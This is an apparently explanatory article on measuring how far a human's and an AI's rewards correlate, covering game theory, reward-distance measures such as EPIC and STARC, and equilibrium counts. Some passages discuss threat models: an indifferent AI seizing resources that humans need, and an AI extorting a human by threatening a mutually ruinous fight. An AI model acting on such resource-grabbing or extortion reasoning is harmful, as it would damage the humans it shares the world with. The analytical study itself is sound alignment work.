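# Reward correlation between a human and an AI agent: what opposed, unrelated, partly shared and identical goals imply

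## What does it mean for a human's and an AI's rewards to be correlated?

Reward correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to +1, how closely the goals of a human and an AI system acting in the same world align. At −1, every gain for one is a loss for the other. At 0, there is no linear relationship between what benefits each of them. At +1, whatever benefits one benefits the other in fixed proportion. AI safety researchers care about this range because designers can rarely specify exactly what a human wants, so the system they build may have a correlation below +1.

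Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, and game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The two fields often have different names for the same structure, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches them term by term. A reward function gives each state of the world, or each outcome, a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. R_H is the human's reward function and R_A is the AI's. A policy specifies which action an agent takes in each state, and the standard assumption is that an agent follows whichever policy earns it the most reward. These definitions don't require an AI to have feelings or wishes. It is enough here to treat an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, as *Human-AI Mutualism Is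 Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) does.

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies these terms to humans and AI, with the human as principal. Delegation can go wrong because the agent's objective differs from the principal's, or because one of them knows something the other does not. LaCroix stresses that either problem is enough on its own, so an agent with exactly the principal's goals can still do what the principal does not want, out of ignorance. Reward correlation measures only the difference in objectives. It also assumes a single principal, but in practice developers, users and bystanders often disagree about what the AI should do.

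In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's reward depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Garrido-Merchán's version, both get 3 if both cooperate and both get 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both defect. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium need not be a good result, since here both players get 1 when they would both prefer the 3 they could have had by cooperating.

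The correlation itself is the Pearson correlation from elementary statistics, for which the letter is ρ:

ρ = Cov(R_H, R_A) / (σ_H · σ_A)

For each outcome, the human's reward differs from the human's average by some amount, positive or negative, and the AI's reward differs from the AI's average in the same way. The covariance, Cov, is the product of these two differences, averaged over all outcomes. The correlation, ρ, is Cov divided by the two standard deviations, σ_H and σ_A, which measure how widely each side's rewards spread. It ranges from −1 to +1. Outcomes that are above average for both or below average for both raise ρ, and outcomes that are above average for one and below average for the other lower it. Doubling every AI reward doesn't change ρ, because dividing by the standard deviations removes the units. Adding ten to every AI reward doesn't change it either, because the AI's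 average also rises by ten.

The correlation ρ is calculated from averages over outcomes, so its value depends on the distribution used to weight them. If the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma are weighted equally, ρ is about −0.69, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Pearson correlation is probably the most familiar measure of agreement between reward functions, but not the only one.

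### From pure conflict to common interest

The idea of sorting games by how far the players' preferences agree is much older than the worry about AI. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) objected to the usual division between zero-sum games, where one player's gain equals the other's loss, and all other games. The opposite of a zero-sum game, in which the players win or lose together, had no name in that scheme. Schelling treated the two as extremes, with the games of ordinary life (strikes, negotiations, price wars, raising children) between them.

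Suppose Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains, out of contact, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins a prize when they get off at the same station and Holmes wins it when they do not, their preferences are, in Schelling's words, "perfectly correlated inversely". If both win by meeting at any station, their preferences are perfectly positively correlated, and their only difficulty is to guess the same station. If both win by meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another, they need each other but disagree about where to meet. Schelling considered calling this an "imperfect-correlation game", but found the name dull and settled on "mixed-motive game". "Mixed" describes the relationship between the players, who are both partners and rivals, even though each knows what they want.

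Sixty years later, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) applied the same division to AI research in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, distinguishing pure common interest, mixed motives and pure conflicting interest. They argue that pure conflict is rare. Two players who each have two options and only rank the possible outcomes can face 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player nearly always gives some pair a reason to work together. They treat an AI that fully shares its principal's goals as the opposite extreme, and leave the problem of how to build such an AI to alignment research.

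Cooperation, communication, deference and the division of resources may all change as a pair moves along this line. Dafoe and colleagues point out that cooperation is impossible in pure conflict but possible, at least in principle, everywhere else. Schelling considered secrecy important in pure conflict and revealing information important when goals are identical. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a machine will defer to human control if its objective is to satisfy human preferences and it is unsure what they are. The division of resources depends on whether the AI gives the human a share because its objective includes the human's welfare or only in exchange for something.

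### Four outcomes

Suppose there are only four possible outcomes, A to D, worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the human, and that the correlation weights them equally. Here are four AIs that might share the world with that human.

| Outcome | Human's reward | AI at ρ = −1 | AI at ρ = 0 | AI at ρ = 0.8 | AI at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
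| D | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AI's favourite | | D | B | B | A |
| Human then gets | | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The human's and the AI's rewards both average 1.5. The human's differences from that average are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the AI's are 0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The products of each pair are 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 4. The squared differences add up to 5 for each side, so the correlation is 4 divided by 5, or 0.8.

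If the AI simply picks its favourite outcome, it picks B at both ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.8. The human gets 2 either way, so the large rise in correlation doesn't help them. This is because ρ reflects all four outcomes, while the choice depends only on which one the AI ranks highest. The correlation would matter if B became unavailable, because the AI would then pick A, the human's favourite, at ρ = 0.8 and D, the human's worst, at ρ = 0.

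AIs with different rewards can also have the same ρ. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four outcomes, and three of them give exactly 0.8. One of these is an AI with rewards of 3, 2, 0 and 1, which would choose A. Only when ρ is 1 or −1 must the AI's reward be a straight-line function of the human's, R_A = a·R_H + b, with a positive if ρ = 1 and negative if ρ = −1. A graph of the AI's reward against the human's would then show all the outcomes on a single line. For values of ρ in between, the points don't all lie on one line, and many different arrangements can give the same ρ.

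Once the players can leave something to chance, agreement on the ranking of outcomes is not enough for ρ = 1, and complete disagreement is not enough for ρ = −1, as Schelling explained in a footnote. An AI whose rewards for A to D are 0, 1, 4 and 9 ranks the outcomes in exactly the reverse of the human's order, yet ρ is about −0.96, which leaves room for a deal. Outcome B gives the human 2 and the AI 1. A lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C gives the human 2.2 on average and the AI 1.6, so both prefer the lottery. With the AI in the ρ = −1 column, no such bargain exists because the two rewards always add up to 3.

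The correlation depends as much on which outcomes are listed as on the numbers attached to them. Schelling insisted that a game counts as pure conflict only if the list covers everything that could really happen, including threats and bribes. Adding a fifth outcome to the ρ = −1 column, a ruinous fight worth −5 to each side, raises ρ to about +0.74 when all five outcomes are weighted equally. Both parties still value A, B, C and D as before, but their strong shared interest in avoiding the fight dominates the calculation. A reported correlation therefore means little unless the reader knows which outcomes it includes and how they are weighted.

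### Shared goals and indifference

Much theoretical work on AI assistants assumes that ρ = +1. In an assistance game, the human and the AI always receive the same reward, but the AI does not know at the start what the reward function is. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes the two as agents who "share a common objective but have asymmetric access to information". In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. Each correct block adds a point to both their rewards and each wrong block subtracts one, but only the person can see the plan. The assistant can therefore build a wall too high even though it has exactly the right goal. This mistake comes from a lack of information, LaCroix's other kind of fault, which ρ does not measure.

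An AI that is indifferent to humans has a reward correlation of 0, though people often picture it at −1. A hostile AI, at −1, wants the human to do badly. It aims for D because D is the worst outcome for the human, and it would give up something else it values to get there. An indifferent AI pursues its own goals without regard to the human's welfare. If its favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the four, the human gets 1.5 on average, compared with 0 from the hostile AI and 3 from the AI with identical goals.

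An AI that is indifferent in this sense still has preferences. If it gave every outcome the same reward, the standard deviation of its rewards would be zero, and ρ would be undefined because the formula divides by that number. Two sets of goals can also be connected when ρ = 0. For example, an AI with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 for outcomes A to D favours the human's best and worst outcomes equally. Anyone who knew the human's rewards could work out the AI's exactly, but the correlation is still 0 because Pearson's measure detects only linear relationships.

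An AI's lack of ill will toward humans is also weak reassurance. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* tries to explain why a truly indifferent AI would destroy life on Earth. It quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that humans are made of atoms it could use for something else. A simple model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares makes this argument more precise. It divides a universe into regions, only some of which matter to an agent's goals. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that highly capable agents in this model nearly always try to extract resources from the regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are worth what it takes to get them.

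When resources are scarce, even an indifferent AI's rewards can be negatively correlated with a human's. In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and a separate quantity, the care weight w, is the share of the AI's objective that consists of the human's payoff. At w = 0, the AI gives humans resources only in exchange for what they provide, such as labour. Once it can do without what they provide, it would rather keep every unit. Across all the possible ways to split the stock, the two rewards then move in opposite directions, and ρ is strongly negative, although nothing in the AI's objective refers to humans. Indifference corresponds to ρ = 0 across a wide range of possible worlds, in which what suits the AI is as likely to suit the human as not. It need not do so across the narrower set of outcomes over which the two compete.

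## How should agreement between two reward functions be measured?

Anyone who calculates ρ has to choose which outcomes to include and how to weight them. It also matters whether ρ describes one pair of reward functions or many possible pairs, and whether it counts reward differences that never affect what an agent does.

### One pair of rewards or many

With outcomes A to D, the human and the AI each had one fixed reward function, and ρ compared the two functions across the outcomes. Researchers who don't know what goals a future AI will have can instead draw many pairs of reward functions from a joint distribution, look at a single state, and check whether the AI's reward there tends to be high in the draws where the human's is high. In that case, ρ describes a population of possible pairs.

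One way to produce any correlation ρ from 0 to 1 is to give the AI an exact copy of the human's reward function with probability ρ, and otherwise an independent draw from the same distribution. A copy's covariance with the human's reward is the reward's variance, σ², and an independent draw's is 0, so the covariance over all draws is ρσ². Both rewards have standard deviation σ, so dividing by the product of the two gives a correlation of ρ.

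In the coin-flip scheme, each AI has either the human's exact goals or goals that take no account of them, so partial alignment arises only by chance. At ρ = 0.8, four AIs in five are copies. Suppose every reward function assigns 3, 2, 1 and 0 to four outcomes in some order, and the AI picks its favourite. The human gets 3 from a copy and 1.5 on average from an unrelated AI, or 2.7 overall. Three fixed orderings have a correlation of exactly 0.8 with the human's, and they give the human 2, 3 and 3, or about 2.67 on average. The averages are close, but the coin-flip scheme leaves the human with 0 in one case out of twenty, while the fixed orderings never give less than 2.

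Under this scheme, any quantity averaged over the draws is a weighted average of its values for identical and independent goals, so it plots as a straight line against ρ on a graph. The straight line comes from the sampling method, and another method could produce a curve.

When there are few outcomes, unrelated reward functions can also correlate strongly by chance. Of the 24 possible orderings of four outcomes, only two have a correlation of exactly 0 with the human's ordering, while eleven have a positive correlation and eleven a negative one. The correlation averages 0 over independent draws, but a single draw can fall anywhere from −1 to +1. The standard deviation shrinks as the number of outcomes grows, from about 0.58 for four outcomes to 0.1 for 101.

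### Which outcomes count

The correlation ρ depends on how likely each outcome is, so it can change even when neither side's goals do. The human values outcomes A to D at 3, 2, 1 and 0, while the AI values them at 2, 3, 1 and 0. If all four are equally likely, ρ is 0.8. If A and B each occur 45% of the time, and C and D 5% each, ρ falls to 0.26. If only A and B can occur, ρ is −1.

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, defines alignment as a correlation under a declared distribution over states, so its value depends on that distribution. Farzulla also warns that an experimenter can label a condition "opposition" without producing a negative correlation among the states that are feasible in the experiment. If an objective is constant, ρ is undefined and some distance measure is needed instead.

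There is no agreement on which distribution over outcomes is right. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) give some weight to every outcome. They rejected counting only the outcomes that sensible players would reach, because those depend partly on the players' skill, and the measure would then mix up disagreement with incompetence. Their choice seems right for describing how far two sets of preferences differ, but for predicting how much harm an AI will do, the outcomes it will steer towards matter more than the others.

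### Rewards that differ but recommend the same behaviour

So far each outcome has had a single reward. In reinforcement learning, rewards usually arrive step by step, so R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. The agent maximises the sum of these rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Neither change affects the Pearson correlation.

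It does not ignore potential shaping, which also leaves the best policy alone. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted on the next step. Over a long run, all the potential terms cancel except −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can affect.

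Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a study, and the human's reward is 1 for every step that ends in the study. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the hall has a potential of 0, and the study has a potential of −2.

| Move | Human's reward | Shaped reward | Both after EPIC's first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to study | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Study to hall | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
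| Stay in the study | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Across these four moves, the correlation between the human's reward and the shaped reward is −0.37. Yet under both rewards the best policy is to go to the study and stay there, and from the hall that policy is worth exactly 10 under either one. Anyone relying on this naive correlation would mistake a perfectly aligned robot for an opponent.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to avoid this mistake. The first stage converts each reward function to a standard form:

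C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over independently drawn random states S and S′ and a random action A. If shaping has lowered all the rewards for leaving state s, it has lowered their average by the same amount, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The other two terms do the same for the state the agent enters and for any constant. In the table's last column, the two reward functions have become identical. The second stage takes the Pearson correlation of the standard forms and turns it into a distance:

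D_EPIC(R_H, R_A) = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 at ρ = 1, about 0.71 at ρ = 0 and 1 at ρ = −1. Because of the square root, the distance is still noticeable when ρ is close to 1. It is 0.22 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.07 at ρ = 0.99.

Training an agent on the AI's reward and watching what it does is a common alternative, but it can mislead. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, two reward functions on a three-by-three grid, Path and Cliff, have the same best route if every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, the best policy under Cliff is to accept a penalty of 1 to stay farther from a drop with a penalty of 4. Someone who watched agents only when every move succeeded would wrongly conclude that the two rewards were equivalent. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

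The EPIC distance also limits the human's regret, which is the reward lost when the AI follows the best policy for R_A instead of the best one for R_H. The regret is at most a constant times the distance, but the constant includes a factor K, which measures how much more often any given move occurs under these policies than in the sample used to compute the correlation.

To see how EPIC could fail, Gleave and colleagues built a false reward for a maze. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. The distance was 0.017 when they sampled random movement and 0.00005 when they sampled an expert's, because neither went near the spot. A mixture of the two wandered more widely, and the distance rose to 0.397. Policies trained on the false reward scored −30.4 on the true one, against −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward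 itself. The false reward encourages an agent to go to the spot that the sample missed, so K is enormous and the guarantee is very weak. For four reward functions learned from data, by contrast, the distance varied by less than a factor of two across the same samples, and their ranking didn't change. EPIC seems fairly robust to ordinary errors but can miss a very wrong reward in a rare state, just as a high correlation can hide a disastrous extreme.

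### Bringing in how the world works

EPIC's first stage pairs states at random, including pairs that no action could connect. This lets researchers compare rewards without knowing how the environment responds to actions. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object that a learned reward function gives unreliable values for these impossible transitions because it was never trained on them. Their distance, DARD, uses the environment's dynamics, the rules for how actions change the state.

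*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach with a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison. Each distance is computed by putting both rewards in a standard form, dividing each by its size and measuring the distance between the results. The standard form removes irrelevant differences caused by potential shaping. It also removes differences in how reward is divided among the states an action can lead to by chance, which don't affect any policy as long as the average reward stays the same.

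A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also proved that it bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, with regret measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret. EPIC has neither property. It can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank every policy identically. Its regret bound depends on the overall size of the rewards, and a loss that is small relative to that size may still be most of the gap between the best and worst policies.

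Gleave and colleagues argued that no distance could give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good and no reward function can cause any regret. STARC avoids this problem by letting the distance depend on the environment, so in such a world the distance between any two reward functions is 0. As a result, a STARC distance measured in one environment may not hold in another. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation, since anyone who can sample from the new environment can recalculate the distance. Recalculation helps less with an AI that may end up in situations nobody has sampled.

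In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Estimates in larger environments are much rougher. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and its own shaped version was about 0.9, although the true value is 0. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order, from the shaped version as the closest to the exact opposite as the farthest.

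These measures resemble ordinary correlation. If each reward function is written as a list of numbers with its average subtracted, ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. STARC distances are equivalent, up to constant factors, to such an angle, calculated only over the differences that policies can affect.

### Correlation and care

The care weight w, the human's share of the AI's objective, is easy to confuse with ρ because both can run from 0 to 1. Suppose the rest of the AI's objective is some other goal G:

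R_A = w·R_H + (1 − w)·G

Let G be independent of R_H and have the same variance σ². The covariance between R_H and R_A is then wσ², and the standard deviation of R_A is σ√(w² + (1 − w)²), so

ρ = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²).

| Care weight w | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation ρ | 0 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 1 |

When G and R_H vary equally, reading ρ as the share of the AI's concern that goes to the human overestimates that share everywhere between 0 and 1. But the conversion depends on the units. If G's standard deviation is ten times that of R_H, a care weight of 0.5 gives a correlation of only about 0.1.

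This mixture never produces a negative ρ, because that would require G to conflict with R_H. G does conflict with R_H when the human and the AI divide a fixed stock and each one's payoff is its share, since G is then a constant minus R_H. The AI's objective becomes (2w − 1)·R_H plus a constant, so the correlation is −1 when w is below 0.5 and +1 when w is above it. At exactly 0.5, the AI is indifferent to how the stock is divided and ρ is undefined. An AI with a care weight of 0.4 has a correlation of about 0.55 with the human when its other goal is independent, and −1 when the two are dividing a fixed stock.

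### Measures from game theory

Game theorists have other ways to express how far interests agree. Some who study signalling, for instance, compare only how the players rank the outcomes. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a measure of conflict of interest for bargaining. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Each side can demand anything from that amount up to the best it could get from a deal. The measure is the fraction of possible pairs of demands that no deal could satisfy. It is 0 if a single deal can give both sides the most they could get.

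If an AI's rewards for A to D are the reverse of the human's, every outcome divides 3 points between them. If both get 0 when talks fail, half of all pairs of demands are impossible to meet, so the conflict of interest is 0.5. If failure instead means a fight that leaves each side with −5, the conflict of interest is only 0.07, because nearly any deal leaves both much better off. Unlike ρ, this measure doesn't require weights for the outcomes, but it does require knowing what happens without a deal.

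Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split each player's payoff into a shared part, which is the average of the two players' payoffs, and a competitive part, which is half the difference between them.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Competitive part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 120, 40 | 40, −40 | 80, 80 |
| Top right | 240, 200 | 20, −20 | 220, 220 |
| Bottom left | 600, 80 | 260, −260 | 340, 340 |
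| Bottom right | 300, 100 | 100, −100 | 200, 200 |

In the competitive game, the first player does best by choosing bottom and the second responds with right, which gives them 100 and −100. In the shared game, the best outcome gives each player 340. Adding the two results gives 440 and 240, which the players can reach by choosing bottom left and having the first pay the second 160. Without an agreement, they would end up at bottom right with 300 and 100. The correlation between their payoffs across the four outcomes is about −0.04, which does not show that cooperation could add 280 to their total.

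The split nevertheless has a simple relationship to ρ. When both players' payoffs have the same variance,

ρ = (V_shared − V_competitive) / (V_shared + V_competitive),

where each V is the variance of one part across the outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shared part has a variance of about 0.56 and the competitive part about 3.13, which gives the −0.69 calculated earlier. The prisoners' payoffs differ mostly in who gets more.

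Adding and subtracting payoffs only makes sense if both players measure them in the same units. Doubling every AI reward, for example, changes the split but leaves ρ unchanged. *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, the later journal version by Kalai and Kalai, limits the theory to games with transferable utility, in which the players can pass value between them, as with money. A human and an AI may have no such shared unit of value.

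### Alignment and capability

A measure of agreement alone cannot predict how well a human will do, because the outcome also depends on how competently the AI acts. Sourbut and colleagues therefore measure the two separately, in games where several humans each delegate to their own AI agent. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn, worth 6 to a car, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's reward by 2 or 3. The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it, and their average reward is lower than the 4 they would average on different roads.

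A car may take the autobahn although its passenger would prefer the scenic road, which is a failure of alignment between the agent and its principal. A car with the right goal may be unable to work out the best route, which is a failure of capability. Cars may also serve their own passengers perfectly and still cause a traffic jam, because their goals conflict or because they can't coordinate.

Sourbut and colleagues give each of these problems its own score from 0 to 1:

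- Individual alignment compares a principal's preferences with its agent's. In the version used in their experiments, it equals 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2), so unrelated goals score 0.29 rather than 0.5.
- Individual capability is the fraction of the reward within its reach that an agent obtains, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment measures how close the agents' goals are to the welfare of the whole group.
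- Collective capability measures how far the agents improve on their worst equilibrium.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that none of the four scores determines the others. They also show that even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly capable on its own, the only equilibrium can leave the principals close to their worst possible welfare. In simulations with about ten outcomes per game, the principals' welfare rose with each score, and alignment mattered more than capability. Sourbut and colleagues attribute this to small games being easy to coordinate in, so it may not hold in larger ones.

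*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measures misalignment in a whole population as the probability that two randomly chosen agents, human or AI, hold incompatible goals. It calculates this score separately for each problem area, since two agents may agree completely about one subject and conflict over another. If a large population divides evenly among three mutually exclusive goals, the score is about two thirds. The score also counts disagreement among humans.

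### A measurement on language models

Most of the numbers so far come from invented games or simulated tasks. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, estimated correlations between language models. One model was the principal, and three others were agents that proposed answers to mathematics problems. An agent's utility for an answer was the share of its attempts that produced that answer. The principal's utility came from its scores for all the agents' answers. The table gives each agent's average Pearson correlation with the principal on three sets of problems, and the percentage of problems on which the correlation was positive.

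| Agent | MATH | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.49 (91%) | 0.26 (73%) | 0.41 (83%) |
| Zephyr | 0.51 (91%) | 0.27 (73%) | 0.38 (83%) |
| Phi | 0.49 (93%) | 0.16 (66%) | 0.22 (72%) |

Zhu and colleagues used these figures to check an assumption behind their proof that a principal does at least as well with several agents as with one. The proof requires that no agent's utility be negatively correlated with the principal's. The averages support this assumption, but they are weak evidence about goals. An agent's "utility" here is closer to confidence in an answer than to a preference, the principal is a model standing in for a human user, and all four models are small by current standards. The correlations also vary considerably between problems. On about a third of the GSM8K problems, Phi's correlation with the principal was not positive.

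## How do conflict and cooperation change as goals move from opposed to shared?

When ρ = −1, no outcome is better for both the human and the AI than any other. As ρ rises, they can begin to gain or lose together. This makes cooperation possible, but also threats and failures to agree on which of several good outcomes to aim for.

### Pure conflict

Suppose the outcomes A to D, worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the human, now depend on both sides' choices. The human picks a row and the AI picks a column at the same time. The AI's rewards are the reverse of the human's, and each cell lists the human's reward first.

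| | AI picks left | AI picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Human picks top | A: 3, 0 | D: 0, 3 |
| Human picks bottom | C: 1, 2 | B: 2, 1 |

No cell is stable, because one player would always rather switch. If the human picks top, the AI picks right. The human then prefers bottom, which makes the AI prefer left, which makes the human prefer top again. The solution is to choose at random. If the human picks top a quarter of the time, the human's average reward is 1.5 whether the AI picks left (¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1) or right (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 2), so the AI can't push it below 1.5. The AI can keep it from rising above 1.5 by picking each column half the time.

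John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with a finite number of moves has such a number, the value of the game. This is the minimax theorem:

max over x of min over y of E[R_H] = min over y of max over x of E[R_H]

Here x and y are mixed strategies, which give each move a probability, and E[R_H] is the human's average reward. The left side is the highest average reward the human can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest the AI can hold the human to. If an AI at ρ = −1 measures its rewards in different units, rescaling them makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's choices.

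The human therefore doesn't need to predict or trust the AI. It also doesn't matter if the game has several equilibria, because they all have the same value and each side can play its part of any of them.

Talking can't help either side unless the other makes a mistake. The human and the AI can each secure 1.5 by ignoring what the other says. Since their rewards always add up to 3, neither can get more than that from a competent opponent, and no deal can give both more. Berg and Weigt, in *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*, describe zero-sum games as admitting no cooperation.

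Threats fail for a similar reason. Threatening someone means saying you will hurt them if they refuse and hold back if they comply. An AI at ρ = −1 gains from every loss it inflicts on the human, so it has no reason to hold back.

### Threats need something to lose together

Adding a fight worth −5 to each side raised the correlation in this example from −1 to about +0.74, but it also makes extortion possible. The AI can demand outcome D, which gives it 3 and the human 0, and threaten to fight if the human refuses. A human who believes the threat does better to give in, getting 0 instead of −5. But the AI would also lose by fighting, so the success of the threat depends heavily on whether the AI can convince the human that it is bound to carry it out.

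Mutually destructive conflict and extortion thus belong to the mixed-motive range. An AI at ρ = −1 is no less dangerous, because it will do as much harm as it can. A fairly high ρ doesn't rule out extortion, and it may be high partly because the human and the AI would both suffer from the same disaster, which is what makes extortion work.

The prisoner's dilemma shows when threats matter as interests converge. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each player keeps a fixed share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other, so that player 1 ends up with s·R₁ + (1 − s)·R₂. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, called reward exchange, to measure how much sharing a game needs before players do better by cooperating.

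| Share each gives away | Correlation ρ | What happens in equilibrium | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | −0.69 to −0.33 | Both defect | 2 |
| 20% to 40% | −0.33 to 0.64 | One defects, the other cooperates | 5 |
| 40% to 50% | 0.64 to 1 | Both cooperate | 6 |

When each player gives away 30%, ρ is about 0.06. A lone defector then gets 3.5 and a lone cooperator 1.5, compared with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. This game is known as Chicken. The best reply to a defector is now to cooperate, so each player wants to be the one who defects. Whoever commits to defecting first, and makes the other believe it, gets 3.5. This commitment doesn't help below 20%, because the other player defects anyway, or above 40%, because a lone defector would have done better by cooperating.

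The middle row of the table also includes an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. Both may then defect, although each would have preferred to give way.

### Counting stable outcomes

To see whether this pattern is typical, researchers study games with random payoffs. Suppose the human picks a row of a table and the AI picks a column, each from N options, and both rewards in each of the N² cells are random. A pure equilibrium is a cell where neither side would gain by switching to another move. The human's reward must therefore be the highest in that column, and the AI's must be the highest in that row.

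At ρ = 0, a cell has a 1-in-N chance of being the best in its column for the human and an independent 1-in-N chance of being the best in its row for the AI. A cell that is both is a pure equilibrium, which happens with probability 1/N². The game has N² cells, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1 for any N.

At ρ = +1, the human and the AI agent get the same reward in each cell of an N × N table of random rewards. A cell is a pure Nash equilibrium if its reward is the highest of the 2N − 1 numbers in its row and column, which has a probability of 1/(2N − 1). The table has N² cells, so the expected number of pure Nash equilibria is N²/(2N − 1).

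At ρ = −1, what is best for the AI is worst for the human. A cell is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium when the human's reward there is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row. Of the (2N − 1)! possible orderings of the numbers in that row and column, ((N − 1)!)² satisfy this condition. Multiplying this fraction by the number of cells, N², gives an expected (N!)²/(2N − 1)! equilibria.

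| Moves for each side | ρ = −1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 50 | about 10⁻²⁷ | 1 | 25.3 |

When each player has ten moves, only about one in 9,200 purely competitive games has a pure equilibrium. In almost all of these games, the players therefore have to randomise, as in the game with top and bottom. A common-interest game always has at least one pure equilibrium, because neither player wants to leave the cell with the highest reward.

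How the count rises between 0 and 1 depends on what produces the correlation. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs*, apply the coin-flip scheme to each outcome separately, so that the second player's reward there copies the first player's with probability ρ. The expected number of pure equilibria is then a weighted average of the values at 0 and 1:

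ρ · N²/(2N − 1) + (1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.5 and N = 10, this is about 3.1. In large games it grows in proportion to N for any fixed positive ρ.

Berg and Weigt instead draw both rewards from a joint normal distribution, or bell curve. In their model the number of pure equilibria grows roughly as N^(2ρ/(1+ρ)), which at ρ = 0.5 is N^(2/3), much slower than under the coin-toss scheme. An equilibrium needs an outcome with exceptionally high rewards for both sides. The exact copies in the coin-toss scheme supply many of these, but with normally distributed rewards, the human's best outcomes are often only fairly good for the AI. In both models, a positive correlation makes pure equilibria plentiful in large games, and under Berg and Weigt's formula they vanish when ρ is negative.

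Positive correlation has a similar effect in games with many players. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (2025) proves that if the correlation stays above some fixed positive level, the probability that a random game has a pure equilibrium approaches 1 as the number of players grows.

### More good outcomes, and more ways to miss them

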